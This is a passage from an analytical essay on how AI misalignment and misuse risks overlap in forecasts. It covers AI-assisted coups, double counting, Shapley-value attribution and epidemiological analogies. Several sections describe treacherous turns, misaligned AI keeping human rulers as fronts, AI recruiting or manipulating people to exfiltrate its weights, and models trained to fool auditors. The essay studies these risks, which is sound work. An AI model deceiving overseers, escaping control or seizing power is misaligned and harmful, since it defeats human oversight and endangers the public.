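4. If the AI is misaligned, it now has those means and few people in a position to stop it. It can take power on its own behalf.

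An ordinary reckless company is better placed at the second step. It may release a system too early, but it doesn't have to hide the project from its staff, its customers or the government, who all want to know if the system misbehaves.

Plotters who rely on secret loyalties have further reasons to avoid scrutiny. Davidson pointed out in the AXRP interview that someone might invent a better test years later and discover what the company had done, so he expects plotters to lock the model away to prevent tests they don't want. Those tests might also have revealed that the model had its own goals. Davidson agreed with interviewer Daniel Filan that plotters would probably want to spread their AI faster than other companies spread theirs, since a coup becomes much harder if a rival's systems control half the army.

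The second step is weaker for some kinds of coup. Davidson thinks the ideal group of conspirators in a company would include both the people who shape the model's behaviour and the people who test it for misalignment. Such a group could keep checking the model in private, perhaps with tests it cannot cheat, while training it to pass the easier tests of outside auditors. A president who openly demands loyal robots has less to hide. Military engineers who believed they were protecting the constitution could spend years looking for unintended goals in the robots, and he would lose their help only once his plans became clear. Finnveden's argument is therefore most convincing for a very small conspiracy, or while a coup is under way.

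### Whether fear of the AI would deter them

Filan hoped that the risk of losing control would deter company leaders from using AI to seize power. If a company can train a model to hide its loyalty to the chief executive, he reasoned, the model could also be hiding goals of its own. Someone who was 95% sure the model was loyal would still face a 5% chance of hastening an AI takeover, and the heads of AI companies already seem to have comfortable lives.

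Davidson was not convinced, because a model that can deceive people need not want to deceive its makers, and the company might have good evidence from examining it during training that it doesn't. He also expects secret loyalties to become possible before AI can scheme without help. A company with a million AI researchers could work out how to teach a model to fool the auditors, whereas a model scheming by itself would have to work out on the spot how to pass each test and when to act.

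He added that a company considering a coup may have already decided to release the model and accepted some risk that it is misaligned. Training it to be loyal to the chief executive might not add much to that risk. Filan replied that the coup would also require giving the model more power than the company had planned. Davidson conceded that this offered some hope, because a company worried about misalignment would hesitate to give the model that power. But he expects companies to put their systems almost everywhere anyway, because they won't be very worried.

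The deterrent depends on what the plotters believe. Davidson agreed that a president who knew his AI was misaligned would be unwise to give it an army, but a president who wrongly trusted it could still stage the coup and would then be "laying the groundwork for AI takeover". Alignment research would not prevent that coup but would change who ruled afterward, so this is a case of conversion. If everyone knew alignment was unsolved, solving it could encourage plotters who had been afraid to try.

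A plotter who goes ahead despite a 5% chance of losing control of the AI is malicious towards the people he wants to rule and reckless about an AI takeover. A plotter with excellent reasons to trust the AI may be making an honest mistake about it, but he is still trying to seize a country. Either way, if the AI keeps the power, the result is a mixed case of misuse and misalignment.

### What it means if the AI hands power back

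Finnveden thought it would be good news about alignment, in a sense, if the coup succeeded and the plotter appeared to be in charge. AI would have shown that it could take over a country on someone's instructions, and it would have handed the power to that person rather than keeping it.

Another participant in the discussion doubted that this was strong evidence. If a misaligned AI found it convenient to use people to take over the United States, it might still find them useful for some time afterward. It could leave them apparently in charge while it gathered more power, and end the pretense later.

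Grey and Segerie describe the general problem as a treacherous turn. A misaligned AI has reason to behave well until people can no longer modify it or switch it off, because revealing its goals earlier would defeat them. Grey and Segerie compare this with King Lear, whose daughters strip him of his privileges and leave him out in a storm once they have his power. Someone who seizes power with an AI's help may likewise not know that the AI will turn on them once they can't stop it.

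How much the plotter should learn from his AI handing power back to him depends on how likely a misaligned AI would be to do the same. Suppose, for illustration, that he was initially 70% sure his AI was aligned with him, and that an aligned AI would certainly hand power back. If a misaligned AI would do so only 10% of the time, he can now be 96% sure. If it would do so 80% of the time, he should be only about 74% sure.

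The first of these figures is more plausible if the AI no longer needs anybody. A system that could already run the army, the factories and the government against everyone's wishes would gain little by waiting. The second is more plausible if the AI still has to worry about foreign nuclear weapons or needs millions of people to keep working. Davidson expects a president who stages a coup to show no more force than he has to, because he benefits if people see his rule as legitimate. A misaligned AI would have the same reason to keep the president in place.

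### A ruler in name only

Finnveden accepted that the AI might keep a human figurehead, but replied that the dispute was partly about definitions. He imagined a case in which, after the coup, the AI systems are almost guaranteed to end up in control. For now, they use a leader who believes he is in charge, because this is convenient in international politics. This could be called a human takeover or an AI takeover, depending on the definition.

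If such a case is classified as an AI takeover, Finnveden can maintain that a human takeover makes a later AI takeover much less likely, because leaders who only seem to be in charge don't count as a human takeover. If it is classified as a human takeover, the claim fails, because an AI takeover would probably follow. He noted that the choice doesn't change in practice how much a coup reduces the risk from AI. But it does affect statistics that list the two kinds of takeover separately.

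If a takeover is defined by who holds decisive power, an AI takeover begins when the systems can overrule the leader, even if they have not yet done so. On that definition, Finnveden's leader is the victim of an AI takeover from the start. But a ruler who follows every recommendation because it is good is still in charge, provided the systems would obey him if he refused one.

This definition identifies who has power, but an outsider may be unable to apply it. The ruler and the AI may not disagree about anything important for years, and until they do, a ruler whom the AI controls looks much like one whom it advises well. A forecaster who needs a visible event could wait until the AI openly defies or removes the ruler. This is easier to check, but it may happen long after the ruler has lost control.

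### A hundred coup attempts

These choices affect the numbers. Suppose, for example, that people make 100 attempts to seize a country with AI. Thirty fail, 50 leave the person who planned them in control, and 20 leave the AI in control, so there are 70 catastrophes.

One analyst labels these cases by what people intended, and another by who has control at the end, which are two of the rules for labelling a mixed case. A third adds the first analyst's misuse figure to the second's misalignment figure.

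| Method | Misuse | Misalignment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By what people intended | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| By who has control at the end | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Misuse from the first row, misalignment from the second | 70 | 20 | 90 |

The first two analysts agree about every event and only use different labels. The third reports 90 catastrophes because he double-counts the 20 rulers who lost control of their AI. He could make this mistake without noticing, since a study of coups might count attempts that put someone in power, while a study of AI takeover might count AI systems that ended up with power.

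The second row also needs a date. Suppose that in 15 of the 20 cases the AI keeps the ruler as a front and reveals this only after a few years. Over the following decades, some of the other rulers lose control to newer systems, and some countries recover a government that answers to the public.

| When somebody checks | The ruler or his successors appear to be in control | The AI is visibly in control | Neither |
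|---|---|---|---|
| One week after the coup | 65 | 5 | 0 |
| Five years after | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Fifty years after | 35 | 27 | 8 |

Two analysts can double count even if both label cases by who is in control. If one counts human takeovers after a week and the other counts AI takeovers after five years, their figures add up to 85, which counts the 15 puppet rulers twice. To avoid this, both need to use the same date.

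Some changes in the table reflect new evidence about who already held power, not a transfer of power. If the AI could have removed the 15 puppets from the beginning, there were already 20 AI takeovers in the first week. By contrast, the rulers who lose control to newer systems did hold power at first. A forecast should specify whether it is about who holds power on the date in question or who appears to hold it.

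The 35 rulers left after fifty years are also a guess. Forethought thinks a coup leader might stay in power indefinitely by having AI systems preserve and pursue his goals. If so, the "neither" column could remain at zero. Human dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died or his supporters deserted him, but AI supporters need not desert him and could keep pursuing his goals after his death.

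The example also shows why the two labels are a poor guide to what would help. Perfectly aligned AI would turn the 20 AI takeovers into human ones, so all 70 coups would still succeed. Preventing half of the attempts would, on average, prevent 25 human takeovers and 10 AI takeovers. The analyst who labels by control could credit alignment research with eliminating 20 catastrophes, even though just as many countries would lose their freedom.

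### Whether a completed coup lowers the later risk

The discussion began when Davidson wrote, in his announcement of the report, that working to prevent coups would be worthwhile, because so few people were doing it, even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. One reader objected that on this assumption a human takeover might be good news, because it could end the competition that causes much of the risk of AI takeover, and so prevent something ten times as bad.

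To illustrate the reader's reasoning, suppose a human takeover does 1 unit of harm and an AI takeover does 10. If the chance of an AI takeover would otherwise be 20%, a human takeover that rules it out prevents 2 units of harm on average and causes 1. The harm prevented equals the harm caused when the chance is 10%, and the reader believed that most people who had thought hard about AI risk would put the chance higher than that.

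Finnveden disputed the calculation's assumption that human takeovers are as likely where AI is dangerous as where it is safe. A coup gives a misaligned AI a good opportunity to seize power, so the plotters who keep power will mostly be those whose AI was aligned. An AI takeover was probably unlikely in their countries anyway, so their takeovers mostly replace futures in which nobody would have taken over. If the chance of an AI takeover there was only 5% (an invented figure), each human takeover prevents an expected loss of half a unit but causes a loss of 1.

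The reader's calculation also leaves out coups that end with the AI in control. In the example, 20 of the 100 attempts end this way, causing 200 units of harm. The expected harm would be the same if nobody attempted a coup and each country had a 20% chance of an AI takeover. The 50 successful dictators add another 50 units, so with these numbers coup attempts make things worse, even assuming that a successful human takeover completely rules out an AI takeover.

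That last assumption is doubtful. The participant who questioned Finnveden's evidence also pointed out that a coup may end the race within one country but not the international race, and expected reckless competition to continue there. Finnveden answered that AI must already be very capable by the time it can carry out a coup. He argued that if the country also had a big lead, it could probably soon end the international race too, and that a leader who had seized power at home would probably be willing to do that. But he conceded that this argument fails if the international race is very close.

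In a close race, the coup might even increase the danger. The new ruler would still have the same reasons to cut safety work, and he might have dismissed many of the people who could have warned him about it. Foreign governments that were willing to tolerate his predecessor might fear him more. In the race models, that fear means greater enmity and fewer precautions.

The same critic gave another reason why a successful coup would be bad news about alignment. Hardly anyone wants a small group to seize power, and practical measures such as better information security and audits of AI systems would make it harder. Some of these measures would also make an AI takeover less likely. If a coup still succeeded in the United States, the country would probably have neglected basic alignment work too. People would have this evidence as soon as the coup succeeded, before anyone could tell whether the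 AI would really obey the new ruler. Getting the power back would then have to outweigh this bad news.

The reader's argument assumes that a human takeover would be a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, but Davidson argues in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* that it might be worse. An AI might have alien values and create nothing worthwhile, which is less likely with a person. But people vary widely in how kind they are, and those willing to seize power are likely to be among the worst. They may be vengeful or sadistic, whereas today's AI systems seem kind and cooperative. Davidson grants, though, that an AI taking over would be some evidence that its makers had failed to give it the values they wanted, which makes the comparison less favourable to the AI. If a human takeover would be worse, the reader's argument fails, and alignment research that turned AI takeovers into human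 ones might make the outcome worse.

### When the AI recruits the people

In the cases so far, a person starts the coup and the AI takes it over. The AI could also act first, as in the mixed case from Shah and colleagues in which a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights.

Under a strict reading of these definitions, this case may not be misuse, because misuse requires a user who instructs the system. Here the system instructs a malicious person, who carries out its instructions. The case is still mixed if anyone who knowingly helps counts as contributing, regardless of who had the idea.

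The recruit may not be malicious either. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) considers employees who might weaken security for an extreme personal reward, and others whom the AI might persuade that it deserves moral consideration and ought to be free. An employee who acts for the reward is at least reckless if he knows what the AI could do once it escaped. One who is persuaded may sincerely believe he is freeing a prisoner. If he had no good reason to expect harm, the catastrophe that follows counts as misalignment alone, even though it could not have happened without him.

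An AI could recruit much more powerful people in the same way. One participant in the discussion of the coup report compared this with the conquistadors, who gained influence by offering ambitious local people more power over their rivals. A misaligned AI might help a general or a president defeat his opponents and gain influence for itself with each success, while he would think of the coup as his own. Richard Ngo's term "misaligned coalition" fits this case well.

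The story of Nathan Reeves shows how hard it could be to tell whether a person used an AI to seize power or the AI used the person. Forethought presents it as a coup by Reeves, but his AI adviser suggested making every future system loyal to him. If the adviser was obedient, it answered a frightened man's question and he misused the answer. If it was misaligned, it may have suggested the plan to put systems it had helped design in charge of the army. Reeves's intentions are the same in both versions, as are his actions up to the day he declares himself head of state, so labelling by human intent gives misuse in both. Labelling by control could separate the two versions, but only once it became clear whether the robots would still obey him.

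## Adding the two risks without counting a case twice

Whichever label a forecaster gives to Reeves's coup, it should add to the total risk only once. If A is a misalignment catastrophe and B is a misuse catastrophe, the chance of at least one of them is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(both)

P(both) is the probability of a catastrophe that involves both misuse and misalignment. Adding P(A) and P(B) counts it twice, so the formula subtracts it once. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that experts put misalignment at 14% and misuse at 10%. If P(both) is 4%, the total is 20%, rather than the 24% we would get by adding the two estimates.

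### When nobody knows the overlap

Even if the overlap is unknown, the two risks set limits on the total. It is at least the larger risk, because the overlap can't exceed the smaller one. It is at most the sum of the two, or 100% if the sum is higher. In this example, the total is between 14% and 24%.

This range is as wide as the smaller risk, as long as the two risks sum to less than 100%. If misuse were only 1%, the total would be between 14% and 15%, so the overlap would hardly matter. Risks that sum to more than 100% must overlap. Someone who assigns a 70% chance to one catastrophe and 60% to the other must assign at least 30% to both happening, since the total can't exceed 100%.

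Two risks are independent if one is equally likely whether or not the other happens. Mixed cases are a reason to doubt that these two risks are independent, because a single event can bring about both at once. If they were independent, the overlap would be 14% of 10%, or 1.4%, and the total would be 22.6%.

In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, suggests a way to check how much the assumption matters. According to the reading notes *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, he would compare the results of assuming that the risks are independent, fully correlated and fully anti-correlated. Here the totals are 22.6%, 14% and 24%, respectively. Ord expects most pairs of risks to be somewhat positively correlated, which would put the total below 22.6%.

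### Two ways for the risks to overlap

Sometimes one event has both causes. EA Forum's *Compound existential risk* uses the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway after a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to theirs. The airport was so congested that planes could not use separate routes for taxiing and take-off, which would normally have kept them apart. A list of deaths caused by terrorism and a list of deaths caused by accidents could both include this collision.

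The risks can also overlap when the world is heading for two separate catastrophes and the first prevents the second. Suppose a terrorist group uses an obedient AI to design a virus that kills everyone in 2040. Without the attack, a misaligned system would have taken over in 2050.

Whether pre-emption causes double counting depends on what the experts were asked. If they were asked how likely a misaligned AI is to take over, they should have left out worlds where the virus strikes first. If they were asked how likely a takeover would be if nothing else happened first, they should have included those worlds. Answers to the first question can be added without correction when at most one catastrophe can happen and it has only one cause. Answers to the second need the formula.

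Pre-emption also requires the first catastrophe to make the second impossible, as extinction would. A takeover could still follow a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity. A human takeover might or might not rule out a later AI takeover.

If a catastrophe needs two causes, removing either prevents it, but if two dangers could each cause one separately, removing the first may only delay the disaster. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, allow for both possibilities by defining a cause as something without which a case of disease would not have occurred at all, or would have occurred only later. In the example, stopping the terrorists gives people ten more years to prevent the takeover.

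### Dividing the mixed cases

The following table gives invented probabilities for catastrophes before some fixed date. It assumes that at most one catastrophe happens, and that preventing one does not leave the world exposed to another.

| Class | Probability in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Misalignment only | 10 |
| Misuse only | 6 |
| Mixed | 4 |
| Total | 20 |

An expert on misalignment who counts every case that involves it reports 14 points, and an expert on misuse who does the same reports 10. Their sum of 24 is 4 points too high because it counts the mixed cases twice.

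An assignment rule removes the double counting, but the choice of rule affects how large each risk looks. The ratio of misalignment to misuse is 14:6 if every mixed case counts as misalignment and 10:10 if every mixed case counts as misuse, so misalignment makes up either 70% or 50% of the total. Analysts who agree about every possible catastrophe will still report different shares if they choose different rules.

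This difference could affect spending. *The Precipice* recommends dividing resources in proportion to each risk's contribution to total risk when the risks are equally tractable, or when nobody knows which is more tractable. A funder with $100 million who followed this advice would give alignment $70 million under one rule and $50 million under the other.

A compromise is to split the mixed cases equally, which gives 12:8. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, gives the same ratio. *The Shapley value for a fair division of group discounts* explains that each contributor receives the average of what it adds, taken over every order in which the contributors could join.

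We can apply this to the table by starting from a world with neither cause and adding them one at a time. If misalignment comes first, it adds 10 points, because the mixed cases also need misuse. Misuse then adds the remaining 10. If misuse comes first, it adds 6 points and misalignment then adds 14. Averaged over the two orders, misalignment contributes 12 points and misuse 8.

Epidemiologists use the same averaging to divide responsibility for disease. In *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020) considered how many cases would disappear if risk factors were removed one after another. A factor's share depends on its place in the order, but the shares always add up to the same total. Ferguson and his colleagues applied the method to ten risk factors for stroke, including smoking, diet and high blood pressure. Ten factors can be removed in more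 than 3.6 million orders, so they averaged over a random sample.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that this method is better than simple counterfactuals, which judge each contributor by comparing the actual world with the world without that contributor. When several parties contribute, the credit assigned by simple counterfactuals can add up to more than the total. In the table, they could credit a successful alignment programme with preventing 14 points and a successful programme against misuse with preventing 10, which adds up to 24, although the total was only 20.

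An equal split is a poor guide to what a programme would achieve. Solving alignment would prevent 10 points of risk if controls on misuse had already succeeded, and 14 if they had failed completely. The equal split gives 12, which is wrong in both cases. The Shapley value is therefore more useful for sharing credit afterwards than for choosing what to do next.

Each risk's total also depends on how many causes the analyst lists. Suppose all the cases behind the 4 mixed points also required a race between companies. If the analyst counted the race as a third cause, each cause would get a third of those points. Misalignment would fall from 12 points to about 11.3 and misuse from 8 to about 7.3, even though the catastrophes were the same.

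### Why shares of blame can exceed 100%

In the invented table, misalignment contributes to 70% of the risk and misuse to 50%. Both percentages are correct, even though they add up to 120%. Rothman and Greenland explain why such shares need not add up to 100%.

In their model, a sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces a disease. Each condition in the set is a component cause. For example, suppose a head injury permanently affects a man's balance, and many years later he falls on an icy path and breaks his hip. The injury, the ice, his shoes and the lack of a handrail may all be components of the same sufficient cause. If any one had been missing, he would not have broken his hip then.

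Rothman and Greenland illustrate the arithmetic with made-up rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 people per year.

| | Does not drink alcohol | Drinks alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Does not smoke | 1 | 3 |
| Smokes | 4 | 12 |

People who both smoke and drink have a rate of 12. Without smoking it would be 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases, or 75%. Without alcohol it would be 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%. The two shares add up to 142% because some cases needed both.

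If neither habit ever prevents cancer, and there are no cases that smoking alone and alcohol alone would each have caused, the 12 cases fall into four separate groups. One would have happened without either habit, 3 come from smoking alone, 2 come from alcohol alone, and 6 need both. Both percentages include these 6 cases.

*On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) gives a similar example with 35 cases of disease among people exposed to smoking and asbestos. Removing smoking would prevent 30 cases and removing asbestos would prevent 25. These add up to 55, more than the total of 35, because the 21 cases that needed both exposures are counted twice.

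Scientists have wrongly expected such shares to add up to 100%. In the 1970s, a paper from the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work might account for as much as 40% of cancer. Some critics added up the percentages due to smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and objected that much less than 40% was left. Rothman and Greenland call this rebuttal fallacious, because a case due to smoking can also be due to asbestos at work. The 40% figure could still have been too high, but the critics could not show that by subtraction. For the same reason, if misalignment contributes to an estimated 70% of AI risk, misuse can still contribute to more than 30%.

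The sum has no upper limit, since analysts can always identify more component causes. They can also define a cause so broadly that it is present in every case. Rothman and Greenland point out that every disease is 100% environmental if "environment" means everything that isn't genetic. Similarly, people build every AI system, so human decisions contribute to every AI catastrophe. A figure for the human share is informative only if it covers only something like malice and recklessness.

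Rothman and Greenland would probably reject the 12:8 split as a description of causes. They give the example of yellow shanks, a trait that certain strains of fowl develop when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains would see the trait as genetic, because only one strain develops it, while a farmer who keeps only that strain and varies the feed would see it as environmental. They conclude that there is no reasonable way to divide the causation between genes and environment. The same is true of a mixed case that needed both a plotter and a misaligned AI.

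Some epidemiologists avoid the problem by reporting combinations of causes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* divides disease among classes of sufficient causes, and the classes' shares add up to 100%. The 10, 6 and 4 in the invented table work the same way.

### When a prevented catastrophe becomes one of the other kind

So far, removing either cause of a mixed case has prevented it completely. Suppose instead that 3 of the 4 mixed points are seizures of power in which the AI escaped the plotters' control, and the other is a reckless release. If researchers solve alignment in the sense of making every AI obedient, the plotters keep control and those 3 points become successful human takeovers. Because of this conversion, solving alignment removes 11 points from the total instead of 14, leaving 9 points, all of them misuse. *Extreme power concentration* also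 warns of human takeovers in a world that has solved alignment.

*What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* explains the distinction that the epidemiologists Greenland and Robins draw between etiologic cases and excess cases. Etiologic cases are those the exposure contributed to, including any that would have happened anyway for another reason. Excess cases are those that would not have happened without the exposure. In the example, misalignment contributes to 14 points of catastrophe risk, but only 11 of them would disappear without it.

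Conversion also changes the equal split. The next table shows how many points each programme removes if it succeeds completely, depending on which programme comes first.

| | Solving alignment removes | Preventing misuse removes |
|---|---|---|
| No conversion, alignment first | 14 | 6 |
| No conversion, misuse first | 10 | 10 |
| No conversion, average | 12 | 8 |
| 3 points convert, alignment first | 11 | 9 |
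| 3 points convert, misuse first | 10 | 10 |
| 3 points convert, average | 10.5 | 9.5 |

With conversion, the two programmes are almost equally valuable, although the catastrophes and their causes are the same as before.

The amount of conversion depends mainly on what people would do with an AI that obeyed them. If all 4 mixed points were reckless releases, solving alignment would prevent all of them, because the companies did not want the harm. (The obedient product could still help a malicious customer, which would add to the misuse risk.)

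Races driven by fear are harder to predict because the outcome depends on the winner's intentions. In the earlier example, where only one of two governments might misuse its AI, 40% of the AI takeovers would become misuse if each side won half the time. If all 4 points of mixed risk came from such a race, solving alignment would remove 2.4 of them and turn the other 1.6 into misuse.

Seizures of power convert most completely to pure misuse when the AI is made reliable, because the plotter intends to rule and only the AI's disobedience stops him. If all 4 mixed points were of this kind, none would disappear. The total could even rise if reliable AI encouraged more coup attempts. Ferguson and colleagues warn of a similar problem in medicine, where improving diet can also lower blood pressure. An analyst who removes one cause while leaving the others unchanged may get the wrong answer.

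Conversion can go the other way too. If the police arrest a plotter but leave his misaligned AI running, the company that built it might release it to the public, and it could then take over. If this happened in 1 of the 3 points, preventing misuse would remove 9 points instead of 10.

All this assumes that aligned AI obeys its operator. In the discussion of Forethought's report, one participant suggested training AI to have some notion of a good purpose for itself and to resist attempts to subvert it. An AI that refused to help with coups would eliminate the 3 points instead of converting them. Another participant objected that giving an AI its own values seems irreversible, so nobody could correct them if they turned out to be terrible for the world.

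The benefit of conversion also depends on how bad the new catastrophe is. Suppose that all 14 points involving misalignment are AI takeovers. If a human takeover is a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, solving alignment prevents as much harm as removing 13.7 points of AI takeover. The figure is 11 if the two are equally bad, and 8 if a human takeover is twice as bad. Davidson takes the last possibility seriously in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, because developers might partly succeed in giving an AI good values but fail to stop it from seeking power to pursue them.

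Policies can also shift risk between the classes. One contributor to the discussion of Forethought's report guessed that merging AI development into a single project would make human takeover more likely and misalignment less likely. A government judging such a project would need to estimate both effects, because the rise in misuse risk could be larger than the fall in misalignment risk.

### How the value of reducing one risk depends on the other

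When two separate dangers could each be fatal, preventing one is worth more if people are likely to survive the other. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) work out what this means for spending. They assume the risks are independent, so the chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each.

In one example, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another, so its chance of surviving both is 1.6% (4% of 40%). Raising the 40% to 80% doubles this to 3.2%. Raising the 4% to only 9% increases it slightly more, to 3.6%.

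Elga and colleagues show that the best way to divide a budget between risks depends on a ratio for each risk, which is the chance of surviving it divided by how much spending the whole budget on it would improve that chance. The best division gives more money to risks with lower ratios. The ratio can be low because money is very effective against the risk or because survival is currently unlikely.

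They also tested how well people make such decisions. They asked 2,072 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent risks to try to prevent every disaster. Participants sensibly gave more to risks that money could reduce, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that people were least likely to survive. A different group was told how many times more likely survival would become if the whole budget went to a particular risk, but did no better. The participants were members of the public, so experienced policymakers might do better.

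The effect is modest when the risks are small. In an online discussion of the research, Elga compared two risks with survival chances of 90% and 99%. A small improvement in the first raises the overall chance of survival by 10% more than the same improvement in the second. If the first chance is 80% instead, the difference is about 24%. Elga credits Ord with making the underlying point earlier, in Appendix D of *The Precipice*, and with noting that it matters little when every risk is close to zero.

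Some people who worry about AI, however, believe the risks are large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misuse has a 50% chance of ending humanity. If misalignment independently has an 80% chance of doing so, eliminating misuse raises the chance of survival from 10% to 20%. If misalignment has only a 10% chance, eliminating misuse raises it from 45% to 90%. A pessimist about alignment therefore has less reason to work on misuse than an optimist does, even if they agree on the risk from misuse.

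Progress against one risk makes work on the other more valuable when the two dangers are separate, but less valuable when a catastrophe requires both. If misalignment at 14% and misuse at 10% are separate and independent dangers, eliminating misuse lowers the total risk by 8.6 percentage points while misalignment remains, and by 10 once misalignment has been solved. In the invented table without conversion, which includes mixed cases, preventing misuse lowers the total by 10 points while misalignment remains, but by only 6 once it has been solved.

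A real forecast would probably include both kinds of overlap, so the formula from Elga and colleagues would not apply directly. A funder can still follow their advice to compare complete spending plans by the total risk each would leave, instead of comparing projects one at a time. In the example with conversion, the total risk is 20% with neither programme, 9% if alignment is solved, 10% if misuse is prevented, and 0% if both programmes succeed. The funder can choose among these outcomes without deciding who is to blame for a mixed case.

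### A procedure for reporting the total

The following steps would let other people check a forecast for double counting.

1. Choose one date and one definition of catastrophe, and use them for every figure. A chance of misuse by 2040 does not belong in the same sum as a chance of misalignment by 2100.
2. Divide the catastrophes into exclusive classes: misalignment only, misuse only, mixed, and neither. The last class includes disasters like the nuclear war that starts because AI has made missiles easier to track.
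3. State the assignment rule for anyone who needs a single label. It should specify whether recklessness counts as misuse, and whether the label depends on what people intended or on who held power at the chosen date.
4. Ask what will happen, and say so in the question. If experts have estimated what would happen if nothing else came first, correct for pre-emption before adding their answers.
5. Estimate the mixed class from both directions. A forecaster who puts misalignment at 14%, and thinks that malice or recklessness would contribute to two-sevenths of those cases, has a mixed class of 4%. If he puts misuse at 10%, he should also think that misalignment would contribute to 40% of those cases. If he doesn't, at least one of his estimates needs to change.
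6. Report the mixed class separately, along with how much of it would convert if either cause were removed.

With the invented numbers, the report would read: "The probability of catastrophe by the chosen date is 20%, made up of 10% from misalignment alone, 6% from misuse alone, 4% from both, and 0% from neither. If every AI were obedient, 3 of the 4 percentage points in the mixed category would become human takeovers."

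## Judging whether the two risks rise and fall together

A forecaster who adds the two risks must subtract the chance that both happen, which depends on whether the risks are correlated. The correlation is positive if the worlds where AI is most likely to escape human control are also those where people are most likely to do terrible things with it, and negative if worlds with more of one risk tend to have less of the other. Ord expected most pairs of existential risks to be somewhat positively correlated. Misalignment and misuse could be an exception, because a person who wants to conquer a country with AI needs AI that does what he wants.

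### Correlated dangers and correlated opinions

Suppose a pessimist puts the risks of misalignment and misuse at 30% each, and an optimist puts them at 3% each. Their estimates of the two risks are perfectly correlated, because the person who gives the higher figure for misalignment also gives the higher figure for misuse. Yet both may believe the risks themselves are independent, in which case the pessimist puts the chance of both occurring at 9% and the optimist at 0.09%.

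People can also believe the two risks are related when their answers show no correlation. Everyone on a panel might answer 14% for misalignment and 10% for misuse, while believing that misuse will be a serious danger only if alignment succeeds. Comparing people's answers therefore can't reveal how the dangers are related. A survey would have to ask each person a conditional question, such as how their estimate for misuse would change if they learned that researchers had solved alignment.

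Disagreement does matter to a reader who can't tell which forecaster to believe. If he gives the pessimist and the optimist equal weight, he puts each risk at 16.5%, and multiplying these figures gives a 2.7% chance of both. But if one forecaster is right about both risks, the chance of both is the average of the forecasters' own figures for it, 9% and 0.09%, or about 4.5%. That calculation makes sense if they disagree about something that affects both risks, such as how powerful AI will become. If the pessimist is just gloomier by temperament, he could be right about one risk and wrong about the other, and the reader has no reason to prefer 4.5%.

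### Why misuse may need obedient AI

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) set out the case for a negative correlation. They use "AGI" to mean AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work, and they begin with an apparent dilemma. If such a system is misaligned, it may take over, because power and resources are useful for almost any goal. If it is aligned, it pursues the goals of some group of people, who could use it to rule everyone else.

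The risk of misuse seems to depend on AI not being misaligned. People who can't control an AGI can't rely on it to help them establish a dictatorship. By this reasoning, every improvement in alignment makes AI more useful to anyone with bad intentions.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that both risks depend on how long the alignment lasts. An AI is statically aligned if its goals agree with its operator's now, and dynamically aligned if they keep agreeing when the operator's goals change. For example, a statically aligned AI trained to seek lawful profits might serve a chief executive well but stop being useful to him if he decides to overthrow the government. Static alignment therefore carries less risk of misuse than dynamic alignment, but more risk that the AI will later pursue goals nobody wants.

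The argument is strongest for seizures of power, in which an AI has to stay loyal through a long plan. A terrorist who wants to know how to make a virus may need only a few accurate answers, so he doesn't need an AI that would stay loyal if he gave it an army. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that partial alignment might be enough for a single catastrophic act. For that kind of misuse, further progress in alignment may add little to the danger that a modest amount already creates.

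### Which alignment techniques could help misusers

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung then examine the techniques that researchers actually use. They think that several of them plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely.

| Technique | What it does | Likely effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Representation engineering | Changes a model's behaviour by inserting patterns into its internal activity, for instance to make it more honest | Raises the risk, because the same method can make a model less honest or more inclined to seek power |
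| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Trains a model on people's ratings of its answers | Raises the risk, because it makes a model more helpful to harmful users too, and others can use it to replace the model's original training |
| Constitutional AI | Works like RLHF, but another AI supplies the ratings | Raises the risk for the same reasons, and its inventors acknowledged that it makes "pernicious systems" easier to train |
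| Robustness research | Keeps a model's behaviour stable when it meets unusual or hostile inputs | Probably doesn't raise the risk, and could stop users from talking a model out of its restrictions |
| AI control | Limits the damage that a model can do even if it is misaligned | A promising way to reduce the tradeoff, though hard to put into practice without other drawbacks |

The danger from each technique depends on who can use it. Anyone who can message a model can try to jailbreak it. RLHF requires at least a service that lets customers train the model further, and representation engineering requires access to the model's internal activity. The developer's staff have that access, and so does anyone who steals the weights or downloads them after an open release. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore worry about the designers of AI as well as its users, and about governments or criminals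 who might coerce the designers.

Companies also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, which should reduce misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this training has never fully worked, and that a small amount of further training can undo it. They also argue that a model without training in helpfulness and honesty would be much less dangerous, even if nobody had taught it to refuse anything.

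That comparison is less useful for deciding what research to fund. Companies train models to be helpful because customers pay for helpful models, and would do so even if nobody worried about an AI takeover. The relevant comparison is between the models they would sell anyway and those they would sell after more alignment research. Research that mainly found hidden goals in models that already followed instructions well might add little to the risk of misuse, while a cheap new way to make any model follow any instruction could add a lot.

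Safety researchers also commonly aim for corrigibility, which means that people can correct or redirect a system after building it. This helps if the system has the wrong goals, but a thief or a dictator could redirect it too. An AGI that resisted such misuse would also be harder to correct if its goals were wrong.

### Why they call it a tradeoff

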